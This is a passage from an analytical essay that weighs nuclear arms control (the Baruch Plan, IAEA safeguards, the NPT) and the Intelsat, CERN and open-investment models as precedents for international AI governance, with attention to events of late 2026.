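| Baruch Plan, 1946 | An international authority would control all dangerous nuclear work | The Soviet Union rejected it |
| IAEA, 1957 | Inspectors check that states don't divert nuclear material from peaceful uses | It still operates, with wider powers since the 1990s |
| Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), 1968 | Most states give up nuclear weapons in return for access to peaceful technology | Nearly every state joined, but four nuclear-armed states are outside it |

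People who treat the three as one may credit the Baruch Plan's untried powers with the record of the other two.

### The plan for an international owner

A committee under two American officials, Dean Acheson and David Lilienthal, developed the reasoning behind the Baruch Plan. Plants that enrich uranium or extract plutonium can supply both power stations and bombs. Inspectors would have to work out what each government intended to do with the product if countries could run such plants, but if countries were barred from running them, any national plant would be proof of a breach. The committee therefore wanted an international authority to control the world's uranium and run the dangerous plants itself, while countries did safer work under licence. The authority would spread its plants among many countries, so that a government that seized the ones on its territory would gain little and alert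 everyone else.

Bernard Baruch, the financier who presented the plan to the UN in June 1946, added that no state should be able to veto its own punishment. The United States would keep its bombs until the system was working. The Soviet Union wanted all bombs destroyed first and the veto left in place. That December a UN commission approved the American plan by 10 votes to 0, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, but the Security Council never adopted it, and the Soviet Union tested its own bomb in 1949.

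*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history and shows that explanations of the plan's failure differ. Zaidi and Dafoe blame Cold War tension, worries about sovereignty, excessive secrecy and domestic politics. Boudreaux and colleagues conclude that Soviet leaders saw the plan as an attempt to preserve American dominance, and warn that rivals will not accept an AI agreement that locks in one country's lead.

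That warning applies to AI only if the American lead caused Stalin's refusal. He had ordered an all-out bomb programme in August 1945, months before the plan existed, so he might have refused fairer terms too. If so, the lesson is that no design will work while a leading power is determined to have the technology for itself.

### How nuclear inspections work

The IAEA grew out of a more modest proposal, made by President Eisenhower in 1953, that the nuclear powers give nuclear material to an agency that would share it for peaceful use. The historian Elisabeth Röhrlich writes in *Can nuclear history serve as a laboratory* that this "Atoms for Peace" initiative was also meant to make nuclear technology respectable despite its risks and to shape the new world order. The agency never became an important supplier of fuel, and its inspections, known as safeguards, turned out to matter more.

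Safeguards are checks that a state has not diverted nuclear material from peaceful uses to weapons. They resemble stocktaking in a warehouse:

1. The state declares its nuclear material and facilities and keeps accounts of them.
2. Inspectors compare the accounts with what they find when they count, weigh and sample the material.
3. Seals and cameras help to show whether anyone has moved it between visits.
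4. The agency works out whether anything is missing:

missing material = opening stock + arrivals − departures − closing stock

Suppose a plant starts the year with 100 kilograms of nuclear material, receives 40 and sends out 30. It should have 110 left, so if inspectors find 109, one kilogram is missing. Measurement errors can cause small gaps, so the inspectors have to judge whether this one is too large to be an error. If the state can't explain the gap, the agency's board of 35 member states can report the state to the UN Security Council.

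The first rules, in 1961, covered only small reactors. The agency could inspect a reactor only if the state had asked it to, or had accepted inspections as a condition of receiving help or supplies. Over the next seven years governments extended the rules to large reactors and to plants that process fuel.

The NPT then made inspections much more widespread. States without nuclear weapons promised not to acquire them and to accept safeguards on all their peaceful nuclear material. In return, they gained access to civilian technology. The five states that had tested a weapon before 1967 (the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France and China) could keep theirs but had to negotiate in good faith on disarmament. Any member can leave with three months' notice. Boudreaux and colleagues think the treaty became possible only once the superpowers were vulnerable to each other and both gained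 from keeping the bomb from everyone else.

### What inspectors missed in Iraq

Until the 1990s, inspectors mostly checked what states declared. Iraq belonged to the NPT, and in the 1980s inspectors regularly visited its declared facilities at Tuwaitha, near Baghdad, and reported nothing wrong. After Iraq lost the Gulf War in 1991, the Security Council gave inspectors far wider rights. They then found a large secret programme to enrich uranium, some of it in buildings at Tuwaitha that they had not been inspecting. At another site that June, Iraqi soldiers fired warning shots while inspectors photographed lorries carrying away enrichment equipment.

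The discovery changed the main question from whether a state's declaration was correct to whether it was complete. In 1992 the agency's board confirmed that inspectors could ask to see undeclared places. Inspectors began to use satellite images, intelligence from governments, and swabs that pick up traces of nuclear work. The Additional Protocol, a model agreement of 1997, requires a state to declare much more of its nuclear industry and admit inspectors to more places at short notice. More than 140 states have brought it into force, but joining is voluntary.

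A proposal for "an IAEA for AI" should specify which version of the agency it means. An agency with the IAEA's 1980s powers could inspect every data centre on a government's list and still miss an important one that the government had left off. Inspectors had wider access in Iraq, but this was helped by Iraq having just lost a war, a condition that the designer of an AI agency can't reproduce.

### How much nuclear control achieved

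In 1963 President Kennedy warned that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons by the 1970s. *Historical Analogues That Can Inform AI Governance* (Vermeer, 2024) counts only ten that have ever acquired them, including South Africa, which later dismantled its own. But Kennedy's forecast is a poor estimate of what would have happened without the Non-Proliferation Treaty, because American protection gave allies such as West Germany and Japan less reason to build a bomb, and building one was expensive. Vermeer notes that Atoms for Peace probably sped up the spread of weapons. India, for example, made the plutonium for its 1974 test in a reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful purposes.

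Many states joined the NPT because they did not want a bomb, which is the selection effect that Downs and colleagues described. The political scientists Matthew Fuhrmann and Yonatan Lupu tried to correct for this in a 2016 study and still found that members were less likely to pursue nuclear weapons. The treaty, the inspections and American alliances together probably slowed the spread of nuclear weapons considerably. Nobody has a reliable estimate of how much the agency contributed, which is what advocates of an AI agency would most like to know.

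### The case for an AI agency

Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, describes one of the more detailed proposals based on nuclear control. National regulators would oversee any AI system whose training used more than a set amount of computation, initially 10^26 arithmetic operations. Developers would have to notify the regulator before training and share the results of safety tests, and might later need approval to train or release a system. An International AI Agency would harmonise the national rules, check that countries enforced them and help spread the benefits of AI. Under a separate "Secure Chips Agreement", modelled on the NPT, only countries that met the agency's standards could import the most advanced chips.

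The proposal copies the NPT's central trade, in which states accept oversight in return for access. It also depends on the largest training runs being hard to hide. Belfield expects that by 2030 a single run could need 5 gigawatts of electricity, as much as a city of a million people uses, and that regulators would have to watch only five to ten companies. But he says the case for the proposal would be much weaker if adding computing power stopped improving AI, if better algorithms greatly reduced the need for it, or if developers could spread training across many sites.

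Other proposals set the threshold far lower. In *International Agreements on AI Safety*, Scholefield, Martin and Barten (2025) found thresholds from 10^21 to 10^25 operations, a 10,000-fold range. They favour a treaty under which a network of national AI safety institutes would audit the largest models and could pause their development. Some of the proposals they reviewed would let only an international laboratory train models above a second threshold. Such a laboratory would resemble the authority proposed in the Baruch Plan more than the IAEA, because it would do the dangerous work itself.

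### Objections and replies

International nuclear inspections already cover private companies. IAEA agreements bind states, which then require companies to admit inspectors, and the agency has inspected privately owned nuclear plants in Japan and Germany for decades. Critics' objection that private companies lead AI development, whereas governments ran the early nuclear programmes, is therefore fairly weak by itself. The greater difficulty is that AI companies often understand their systems better than any government does, so a national regulator may be unable to check the companies' declarations before passing them on.

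Others argue that governments agreed about nuclear danger after Hiroshima but do not agree about AI. Röhrlich considers this account of nuclear history too simple. Founding the International Atomic Energy Agency took more than a decade after the war, and several people involved in early nuclear policy thought they could not stop the bomb from spreading. She also rejects the idea that nuclear technology, unlike AI, has a clear line between peaceful and dangerous uses. Most nuclear crises were about where that line lay, and states had to negotiate it. These are good replies to anyone who thinks governments must agree about a danger before they can build an institution to control it. But governments in 1946 knew what a nuclear weapon could do to a city, while governments today still disagree about the worst realistic outcome of AI.

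The agency's weak enforcement is a harder objection to answer. In 1992 its inspectors found that North Korea's declaration did not match their samples. North Korea refused a special inspection in 1993, left the NPT in 2003 and tested a weapon in 2006. In June 2025 the agency's board found Iran in breach of its obligations. Israel attacked Iran the next day, the United States bombed Iran's enrichment plants soon afterwards, and Iran suspended cooperation with the agency. Defenders can fairly say that the inspectors did their job in both cases by warning other governments. An AI agency might give similar warnings, but they would be useful only if governments could agree on a response.

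A response would be especially difficult for AI because of who would be inspected. The nuclear system mainly checks states that don't have the weapon, and the states that do have it support the checks. Most proposals for AI would inspect the leading countries. The United States has about three-quarters of the world's AI supercomputer performance and China about 15 per cent, according to figures from the research group Epoch AI cited in *The Open-Weight Paradox* (Gomes, 2026). Both have a veto in the Security Council, so an agency that reported its findings there, as the IAEA does, could not count on action against either.

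The treaties between Washington and Moscow are a closer precedent for inspecting the leading powers. Under the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty of 1987, each side let the other's inspectors watch it destroy a whole class of missiles. But that treaty involved only two governments and weapons they owned, and it ended in 2019 after the United States accused Russia of breaking it.

An AI inspector would also learn less from a successful visit than a nuclear inspector does. A nuclear inspector who finds all the plutonium in the store knows that nobody has made a bomb from it, but an AI system may still be dangerous even if the company has run every required test. Scholefield and colleagues quote the UK's AI Security Institute as saying that such tests can't yet certify that a system is safe.

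### Chips in place of uranium

The most common objection is that inspectors can't count software as they would a physical material, because anyone can copy a trained AI model in minutes and send it abroad. Supporters of an agency reply that training the largest models takes tens of thousands of specialised chips, which inspectors can count. In their view, the chips are the equivalent of fissile material, the uranium or plutonium needed to make a bomb.

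AI chips are in some ways easier to control than nuclear materials and equipment. Belfield reports that each item on the international list of sensitive nuclear goods has between 6 and 59 manufacturers, while many steps in making AI chips depend on one to three companies. Plutonium also stays usable for thousands of years, but chips go out of date within a few, so a country that loses its supply of chips soon falls behind.

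Inspectors could also account for chips much as they account for nuclear material. If a country has imported 50,000 chips and scrapped 2,000, inspectors who find 47,000 know that 1,000 are missing. But the same chip can be used to predict the weather or train a dangerous model, so inspectors would also need to know roughly how the remaining 47,000 were being used. Belfield suggests usage reports that keep the content of the work private. Baker, one of the researchers in Hatz's review, thinks such problems could become as manageable as the ones nuclear inspectors already handle, provided governments develop the methods in advance.

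There are other differences as well:

- **Detection.** Fissile material gives off radiation and enrichment leaves traces, but a box of chips does neither. Gomes cites an American case in which a network smuggled at least 160 million dollars' worth of restricted Nvidia chips between October 2024 and May 2025, using false shipping papers.
- **Quantity.** The amount of plutonium in a simple bomb depends on physics and changes little. The computation needed to reach a given level of AI ability keeps falling. If it halved every eight months, it would fall by a factor of 64 in four years, and a threshold of 10^25 operations would have to drop to about 1.6 × 10^23 to catch the same systems. At that level it would cover many more developers.
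- **Copies.** Every bomb needs its own fissile material. A trained model doesn't use up the chips that produced it, and a thief who copies it needs far fewer chips to run it than its developer needed to train it.

The last difference limits chip control the most. Gomes points out that many models are already public, and that people can run the smaller ones on ordinary computers and remove their safeguards cheaply. Chip controls can delay the next dangerous capability and limit how many copies someone can run at once, but they can't recall a model that has spread. Gomes therefore wants controls built into the hardware and an international body that is "functionally analogous, though not identical" to the IAEA.

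In Bartha's terms, chips share with fissile material the feature that let suppliers restrict who could build a bomb. They lack the feature that made stocktaking of fissile material informative, which was that material in storage could not also be in a weapon. The nuclear precedent therefore supports the idea of a chip agreement more than the idea that inspectors could confirm what AI developers are doing.

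### Uses that need less likeness

Most of the works in Hatz's review that discuss an "IAEA for AI" stress its limits, and many argue against copying any single institution. Hatz still concludes that the comparison is valuable, because researchers use it in three ways that don't require AI to be much like nuclear technology.

Nuclear history offers AI governance concepts, warnings, and a precedent that makes bold options respectable. Hendrycks and colleagues adapt the concept of mutual assured destruction, the idea that neither superpower would attack because both would be destroyed. In their "mutual assured AI malfunction", rivals hold back from a dash for superintelligence because each could sabotage the other's data centres. The warnings include the failure of the Baruch Plan. Ord adds a warning about secrecy: Soviet spies obtained the Manhattan Project's secrets despite its tight security,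 so he doubts that a leading AI developer could count on keeping a long lead and doing its safety work at the end. The precedent comes from the years 1944 to 1951, which Zaidi and Dafoe describe as a rare time when influential people seriously considered giving up a national monopoly. Today's advocates of international control can therefore say that they are not the first.

Hatz is right that these uses can remain valid even if AI and nuclear weapons differ greatly, but none of them shows that an AI agency would reduce the danger. A concept borrowed from nuclear control helps people ask better questions. Nuclear deterrence, for instance, depended on each side being able to recognise an attack and strike back. Anyone who borrows the idea should therefore ask whether a government could tell how close a rival was to superintelligence, which only evidence about AI can answer.

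The third use supports even less than it may seem to, because the Baruch Plan shows only that a powerful government can propose to give up a monopoly, on conditions that its rival refuses. That answers the objection that the idea is unthinkable, but it doesn't show that the idea could work. The fur seal treaty is stronger evidence, because the states that signed it did give up a profitable hunt.

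Warnings drawn from nuclear control come closest to a claim about whether an AI agency would be effective, and they mostly count against one. Enforcement of nuclear rules is weak for a known reason, the veto in the UN Security Council, and that veto would be present for AI too. The IAEA's successes are harder to transfer because their causes are less certain and some of them, such as American protection of allies, have no clear counterpart for AI.

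Hatz's selection method also favours a positive view of the comparison. She included works that draw on nuclear history to give advice about AI, and excluded those that discussed the analogy without engaging closely with a nuclear case or theory. Researchers who thought the comparison useless had little reason to write a work that would qualify. The review is therefore good evidence of how people use the analogy but weaker evidence of how useful it is. Hatz also repeats Zaidi and Dafoe's warning that nuclear history is a single case, so the 43 works about it do not provide independent precedents.

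### Four technologies

Vermeer, a researcher at the think tank RAND, compares AI with three other technologies as well. His ratings depend on features that bear directly on whether a rule can work:

| | Serious safety or security risks | Hard for newcomers to develop | Physical things to control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear technology | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| The internet | No | Less and less | Yes |
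| Encryption | Yes | No | No |
| Genetic engineering | Yes | No | Yes |

The early internet seemed to pose little danger, and the American government paid for research and then left most decisions to engineers and companies. Vermeer considers this a success, though he notes that a different design might have made censorship harder.

Attempts to control encryption went worse. After academics in the 1970s invented a practical way for strangers to exchange coded messages, the US government treated strong encryption as a weapon and restricted its export. Determined users obtained it anyway, and American software firms lost sales. The weaker versions that companies made for export left security holes that experts were still finding decades later. The government dropped most of the restrictions within a few years of a critical report in 1996. Trained AI models are also software, so Vermeer advises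 against any system that depends mainly on stopping their distribution.

In genetic engineering, scientists at first regulated their own work. In the 1970s they paused certain experiments that combined DNA from different organisms, and laboratories everywhere observed the pause. The community was small and agreed on the risks. In 1975 about 140 scientists, lawyers, journalists and officials met at Asilomar in California and agreed on safety rules under which the work could resume. A later consensus against editing human embryos for pregnancy did not hold, and in 2018 a Chinese scientist announced the birth of the first gene-edited babies. When campaigners called for a pause in AI development in 2023, even many of the people who had signed the call ignored it.

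Vermeer then describes three possible futures. If AI is very dangerous, expensive to develop and dependent on things that governments can monitor, nuclear control is a suitable model. If AI poses little risk, the internet is a better one. If AI is dangerous but cheap to develop, he suggests a model closer to the governance of genetic engineering and warns against repeating the mistakes made with encryption. People who disagree about which precedent to follow may therefore be disagreeing about how AI will develop.

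Since Vermeer wrote in 2024, the first and third futures have arrived together. The most capable systems still need enormous data centres, as in the nuclear comparison. But anyone can often download a model that matches the leading systems of a year or so earlier, and for those capabilities the encryption comparison fits better. A nuclear-style agency could therefore be useful for a limited time after each new capability appears. Its usefulness would depend on whether people used that time to prepare, for instance by repairing software before attackers had equally good tools.

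Vermeer also thought that accounts of an AI catastrophe were too vague to unite governments as the nuclear danger had. Global Issues' *Bridgetown AI summit to tackle safety as risks outpace capacity to respond* (2026) reports that 135 leaders raised worries about AI during the UN General Assembly's main week in 2026, up from three in 2017. This growing concern does not necessarily mean that leaders agree on what to inspect.

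### Official positions in late 2026

Officials often use the nuclear comparison to show that the world has managed dangerous technology before. When the Security Council debated AI in September 2025, Guterres cited nuclear arms control and aviation safety as successes (UN News, 2025). The members still disagreed about whether to govern AI centrally or through national rules (CADE, *UN Security Council holds high-level debate on artificial intelligence*). Robinson, a former president of Ireland, and Üzümcü, a former head of the body that inspects chemical weapons sites, make the same appeal to past success in *How to Govern the Existential Risk of AI* (2026).

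In September 2026 Ivonne A-Baki, a candidate to succeed Guterres, called for states to regulate AI the way they regulate nuclear weapons, according to Lrytas' *Kandidatė į JT vadoves* (2026). She said the United States and China would have to agree on it. The following month Vadim Kozyulin, a researcher at the Russian foreign ministry's Diplomatic Academy, told Lenta.ru that an AI counterpart of the IAEA was unlikely because the technology's spread is so hard to control. He was giving his opinion as an expert, not stating Russian policy.

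On 23 November, at an AI safety summit in Barbados, Guterres asked governments to develop a multilateral framework with independent oversight within a year. According to Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026), he wanted independent ways to evaluate powerful systems and more openness about serious incidents. The Munich Eye's *Antonio Guterres urges AI risk framework within a year at Barbados summit* (2026) reports that he suggested starting with shared safety measures, an evaluation system and minimum oversight requirements. Governments could take that first step without creating an inspectorate. The Barbadian prime minister, Mia Mottley, said that every country should be able to build and use AI on its own terms, which resembles the demand for access that the NPT had to satisfy.

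The two countries with the most computing power had different plans. The United States had already voted against the appointments to the UN's AI panel. In September President Trump brought together leading executives, who signed an agreement that relies mainly on self-regulation, according to The Brussels Times' *UN chief calls for independent oversight of AI risks* (2026). China had proposed a world organisation for AI cooperation in July 2025, emphasising shared technology and coordinated rules. Guterres's deadline also looks short, given that the IAEA opened more than three and a half years after Eisenhower proposed it, even though both superpowers had come to support it.

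## Intelsat and CERN as models for an international AI project

An inspectorate like the IAEA would leave AI development to companies and check what they did. Some people would rather have governments build the most advanced systems together, which is closer to the Baruch Plan. Such a project would aim to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches the most capable people at essentially all economically useful mental work. Advocates of a joint project usually cite CERN, the European physics laboratory. *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025) proposes a less familiar precedent, Intelsat, the consortium that built the first global satellite network. The philosopher William MacAskill and the researcher Rose Hadshar wrote the report for Forethought, a research group that studies advanced AI.

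### A network with many owners

In April 1961 the Soviet Union put the first person into space. Two days later President Kennedy asked his aides how the United States could win the space race, and one of their answers was a worldwide network of communications satellites. The telephone company AT&T already had plans for an international network. But its satellites would have flown at medium altitude and moved across the sky, so it would have needed many of them and expensive ground stations to track them. AT&T also had little commercial reason to serve poor countries, which the government most wanted to win over.

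In 1962 Congress set up a private company, the Communications Satellite Corporation (COMSAT), to build a global network with other countries. Telecommunications companies and the general public each got half of its shares, and the president appointed 3 of its 15 directors. Two years later the United States, a group of European countries, Canada, Japan and Australia signed the interim agreements that founded Intelsat. The members owned the satellites jointly, while COMSAT managed the system and hired other companies to build it. Each member invested capital and paid for its use of the network. In return it received satellite service, a share of the profits, access to the technology, and contracts for its companies if they could compete on price and quality.

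Intelsat launched its first satellite in April 1965. By 1969 the network reached every continent, in time to broadcast the moon landing.

### One vote under the 1964 rules

Intelsat members' votes depended on their expected use of the network, estimated from their international telephone traffic. MacAskill and Hadshar put the initial American share at 60.1 per cent. New members could take up to 17 per cent between them, reducing the founders' shares in proportion, but the American share could never fall below 50.5 per cent. These figures are slightly inconsistent, because if new members took the full 17 per cent, a 60.1 per cent share would fall to just under 50 per cent. Other histories give a starting share of 61 per cent, which would fall to about 50.6 per cent.

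The United States held more than half the votes in Intelsat, so it could block any decision. But to pass any of fourteen kinds of important decision, it also needed the support of members who held another 12.5 per cent of the votes. For some of these, including budgets, contracts and launches, that requirement fell to 8.5 per cent if the members had not agreed after 60 days.

Suppose the United States wants to give a satellite contract to an American company, and the Europeans all vote against it:

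1. The United States has 60.1 per cent. Canada, Japan and Australia support it and have 8.5 per cent between them, which makes 68.6.
2. The contract needs 60.1 + 12.5 = 72.6 per cent, so it fails.
3. After 60 days it needs only 60.1 + 8.5 = 68.6 per cent, so it passes.

If Canada had sided with Europe, the contract would have failed a second time. The Europeans could therefore delay such a decision but couldn't block it alone, and the Americans always needed some allies. In practice, the members made most decisions unanimously. The voting rules probably mattered mainly because the members knew what would happen if they failed to agree.

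### Why the allies accepted it, and what made it work

European governments considered building a rival system but lacked the technology. They accepted American control partly because it was temporary. The interim agreements committed everyone to negotiate permanent ones, and all sides expected Europe to have more bargaining power by then. Those talks began in 1969, and the new agreements took effect in 1973. They capped the American share at 40 per cent, however much the country used the network, and ended COMSAT's role as manager after a transition that lasted until 1979. They also made it easier for members to set up regional systems.

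Regional satellites and fibre-optic cables later took much of Intelsat's business. Its members privatised it in 2001, after competition pushed down prices and the end of the Cold War removed much of the American motive for supporting it.

Intelsat was probably effective. MacAskill and Hadshar think the likely alternative was an AT&T monopoly that would have mostly served rich countries. The monopoly might have started sooner, but poor countries would probably have waited much longer for a connection.

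It is less clear how much of this success came from joint ownership. COMSAT had ordered the first satellite before the other countries signed. The United States also had the only Western rockets that could launch such satellites, and in 1965 it banned American launches of communications satellites outside Intelsat. When France and West Germany needed a rocket for their Symphonie satellite in 1974, the Americans agreed to launch it only if it did not compete commercially. Europe's own rocket, Ariane, first flew in 1979, and a European regional system was operating a few years later. The American monopoly on launches had helped Intelsat keep its hold on the market, which weakened once the monopoly ended.

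### The plan for AGI

MacAskill and Hadshar draw several lessons from this history. A country that could act alone may still prefer partners. A small group can reach agreement quickly, especially if it leaves the hardest questions for later. Intelsat's founders signed their agreements two years after the American law passed. Weighted voting can give the leading country control and its allies real influence. A joint project can also change which version of a technology gets built, as happened when the American government chose high-orbit satellites that stay above one spot on the ground. MacAskill and Hadshar think Intelsat is a promising model if there is going to be a joint AGI project, but they don't claim that such a project would be a good idea.

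MacAskill went further in Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026), which includes a draft treaty. The founders would be the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, along with four countries essential for making chips: the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. They would hire one or more companies to develop AGI and ban the most advanced training anywhere else on their territory. The United States would have 52 per cent of the votes, enough for most decisions. Major ones, such as what goals to give the AI, would need two-thirds of the votes and the agreement of two-thirds of the founders.

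The other eight founders would together have 15 per cent. If every share carried a vote, the nine founders would have 67 per cent of the vote, barely more than two-thirds, so if one founder dissented, the United States could need support from later members. This would limit the United States more than Intelsat did. MacAskill is tentative about the whole plan. He worries about bureaucracy, bad decisions and the concentration of power, and says many of the details are surely wrong.

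### Four disanalogies

MacAskill and Hadshar discuss four differences between satellites and AGI and argue that none of them defeats the model.

AGI could be worth far more than satellites. This might make agreement easier, because even a small share would be worth an enormous amount, but it also gives the leading country more to gain from breaking the agreement and keeping everything. In Downs and colleagues' model of tariff treaties, the temptation to cheat grew faster than the benefits of cooperation, and the same could happen with an international AGI project.

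AGI would also matter more to armed forces. MacAskill and Hadshar suggest limiting membership to countries that already share intelligence, or giving a wider group of members less access to the technology. This would help with trust, but it wouldn't separate civilian from military technology, as was possible with satellites. Armed forces built their own secret satellites, so governments could share a civilian network without sharing military systems. That separation is much harder with AI because the same model might both write software and plan a cyberattack.

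The United States depends on its allies more than it did in the 1960s. It needs chips from the Taiwanese company TSMC, which uses machines from the Dutch company ASML. MacAskill and Hadshar say this gives both sides more reason to make a deal, although the allies might hold out longer for good terms. The argument is plausible, but Taiwan, which has the most important chip factories, would have no founder's vote, because MacAskill left it out of his proposed founding countries to make it easier for China to join.

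Governments did much of the early work on satellites, while companies lead in AI. MacAskill and Hadshar expect governments to become more involved because of AI's cost, military importance and safety risks, but they say it is unclear when this will happen or how much it will make up for governments' small role so far. Private investment in AI since they wrote has made this difference from satellites larger.

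### Private money in late 2026

COMSAT raised $200 million by selling shares in 1964, about $2 billion in today's money. Anthropic (2026), which develops the AI system Claude, announced on 20 November that its share offering had raised about $93.5 billion and that seven technology companies had bought another $26 billion of shares. The total is about 60 times what COMSAT raised, after adjusting for inflation. The offering was already a record at its initial size of $81.3 billion, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026).

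Even that covers only a small part of the company's plans. ABC News' *Anthropic posts $17B quarterly revenue but losses continue in fresh IPO filing* (2026) reports that Anthropic has committed to spend $895.4 billion on computing and infrastructure, $70 billion of it within 12 months.

MacAskill and Hadshar suggested that the cost of AGI might push companies towards working with governments. So far, investors have been willing to pay instead. This could change, since Anthropic's commitments are about 13 times its annual revenue at the latest quarterly rate. If investors lost confidence, the companies might become much more interested in a partnership with governments.

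MacAskill expects the largest training run to cost $1 trillion by the end of the decade, and he wants the joint project to train on a larger scale than companies would. The founding countries would invest in proportion to their shares. To raise $1 trillion, the United States would contribute $520 billion, the other eight founders would contribute $150 billion in total, and later investors would provide the remaining $330 billion.

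Control of the companies is probably a bigger obstacle than money. Congress created COMSAT specifically for the satellite project, and AT&T could not launch satellites without the government's rockets. AI developers, by contrast, already have the staff, systems and customers. Under MacAskill's plan, a few of them would become contractors and the others would have to stop their most advanced work. Anthropic's new shareholders have just invested in the expectation of profits that the company might then have to give up.

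The American government also seems less interested in partners than it once was. In 1961 it wanted them so much that it committed to an international system before consulting anyone abroad. In 2026 it voted against appointing even a scientific panel on AI. MacAskill accepts that much of what his plan requires is far from likely today, and offers it in case a shock changes what political leaders want. That seems the right way to read it.

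### What CERN can show

Twelve European countries founded CERN in 1954, when none of them could match American physics alone. Its members pay roughly in proportion to national income, so Germany contributes about a fifth of the budget, but each member has one vote on the governing council. The founding convention rules out work for military purposes and requires CERN to publish its results or make them generally available.

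The arrangement has held up well. In 1993 the US Congress cancelled the Superconducting Super Collider, a giant accelerator in Texas, after spending about $2 billion. The following year CERN's members approved the Large Hadron Collider, which physicists used to discover the Higgs boson in 2012. One reason for the difference may be that a government that drops out of a joint project lets down its partners as well as its own scientists. CERN's machine was also cheaper because it could go in an existing tunnel.

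People use "CERN for AI" to describe two rather different proposals. The first is a shared computing centre for researchers, which is roughly how the European Commission presented its plan for AI "gigafactories" in 2025. CERN is a good precedent for this because a large computer, like an accelerator, is too expensive for most universities, but many teams can take turns using it.

The other proposal is a single international laboratory that would build the most advanced AI. CERN is a much less useful model for this, because discoveries like the Higgs boson can't be sold or used in war, so its members lose little by publishing them. CERN did once produce something of huge commercial value, the World Wide Web, but it gave the software away in 1993, and companies elsewhere made most of the money. Governments that had spent hundreds of billions on AGI would be unlikely to give it away.

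An international AI laboratory might have good reasons for secrecy. If it built a dangerous system, it would have to keep that system from thieves and spies while employing staff from many countries. CERN has no experience of protecting its research in this way. Politics has affected even physics, as CERN ended most of its cooperation with Russia in 2024 because of the war in Ukraine.

### Bostrom's alternative

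The philosopher Nick Bostrom argued in 2025 that it might be better to work with existing companies. Under his "open global investment" model, one or more companies would develop AGI, and people and governments all over the world could buy shares in them. The host country, probably the United States, would regulate the companies but promise not to seize them. Even rival governments could invest, perhaps up to 20 per cent per country.

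Bostrom prefers this to a project modelled on Intelsat partly because it would be quicker, since it needs no treaty, little public money and no new kind of organisation. AI companies would also prefer it to becoming contractors. He thinks American politicians and business leaders who owned shares in an AI company would resist its nationalisation, and foreign governments that owned shares would have less reason to race against it or sabotage it. He concedes that an official project might seem more legitimate, and that other countries might dislike the United States collecting most of the tax.

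Bostrom also argues that shareholding would spread the benefits more widely than an American government project. He uses the Gini coefficient, which is 0 if everyone has the same amount and close to 1 if one person has everything. If Americans, 4.2 per cent of the world's people, owned AGI in equal shares and nobody else owned any, the coefficient would be 1 − 0.042, or about 0.96. He estimates 0.90 to 0.92 for share ownership worldwide, which is still very unequal, but slightly less so. However, this compares shareholding only with a purely American project. An Intelsat would also spread the benefits more widely than such a project, since several governments would own it on behalf of their citizens, and MacAskill's version reserves 10 per cent for countries that obey the rules.

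Anthropic's share sale moved the industry towards Bostrom's model by letting members of the public invest directly in a leading developer. *Anthropic begins trading on Nasdaq in record-breaking IPO* (Revell, 2026) reports that up to 20 per cent of the shares on offer were for ordinary investors. But the offering was only about 7 per cent of the company, so those investors got at most about 1.4 per cent of it.

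Anthropic's public shareholders got even less influence. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, explains that a company owned by the seven founders holds a single share with 50.1 per cent of the votes, and public shareholders split the other 49.9 per cent. A separate trust elects most of the board. Anthropic warns in its filing that public shareholders generally can't affect the outcome of a vote. They could decide one only if most of the founders failed to agree.

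| | Largest holder's votes | What the others can do |
|---|---|---|
| Intelsat, 1964 | United States, 60.1% | Block important decisions |
| MacAskill's AGI project | United States, 52% | Block major decisions |
| Anthropic, late 2026 | Founders, 50.1% | Very little unless the founders disagree |

Bostrom allowed for special founders' shares, which may be sensible if the founders care more about safety than investors do. But these shares weaken his argument that investment would give foreign governments a say. A Chinese fund that bought Anthropic shares could profit from them without gaining real control over what the company built. Profit alone might be enough for a pension fund, but probably not for a government worried about its security.

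Bostrom's plan also depends on the host government keeping its promise. The Suez Canal Company is a discouraging precedent. French investors held many of its shares and the British government owned 44 per cent, but Egypt nationalised it in 1956. Egypt later compensated the shareholders but kept the canal. To reduce this risk, Bostrom suggests spreading data centres across several countries, or giving foreign governments a joint means of switching them off. Investors would have to trust that these safeguards would work against the United States, which is far stronger than Egypt was.

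### How much one success can prove

Intelsat is the one satellite consortium MacAskill and Hadshar can cite, whereas Bostrom can point to thousands of companies with foreign shareholders. It shows that governments can jointly build a technology with commercial and strategic value, but it is much harder to infer from one case how likely the next attempt is to succeed.

If governments had tried ten such projects, each with an 80 per cent chance of success, at least one would almost certainly have worked. If each had only a 20 per cent chance, the probability of at least one success would still be 1 − 0.8^10, or 89 per cent. Finding one success is therefore very weak evidence about which figure is right.

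Failures are easy to find too. In the 1960s, six European countries and Australia formed an organisation to build a satellite launcher. Britain made the first stage of the rocket, France the second and West Germany the third. The rocket never put a satellite into orbit, and the members gave up in 1973. ITER, an experimental fusion reactor, has seven members, including the United States, China and the European Union, which supply many of its parts. When they signed the agreement in 2006, they hoped to start the reactor in about ten years. They now plan to begin research in 2034.

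The rocket and the reactor projects both divided the work among the members, so that each country's industry got a share. Intelsat had one manager, which gave contracts to whichever companies offered the best price and quality. Three cases can't prove that this is why Intelsat did better, and the fusion reactor was a much harder engineering problem. But it is a plausible explanation, and the designers of a joint AI project could copy Intelsat's way of awarding contracts. They would have to resist members who wanted a data centre or a research team at home in return for their money, and MacAskill's plan already includes spreading the data centres among the founders.

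## When differences make a precedent useless

Anyone who copies Intelsat's way of awarding contracts for an AI laboratory has to decide which differences between the laboratory and a satellite network matter. Scholars have proposed several procedures for deciding this, and people can use them to identify many bad arguments. But some differences are so important that people can learn nothing from an old institution about how a new one would perform, however carefully they compare the two.

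### Four procedures

The political scientist Richard Rose set out one of the best-known methods in *What is Lesson-Drawing?* (1991). A government unhappy with its own policy looks at programmes in effect elsewhere and models how one of them works. It then designs its own version, which may be anything from a close copy to a programme only inspired by the foreign one, and estimates what would happen if it adopted that version.

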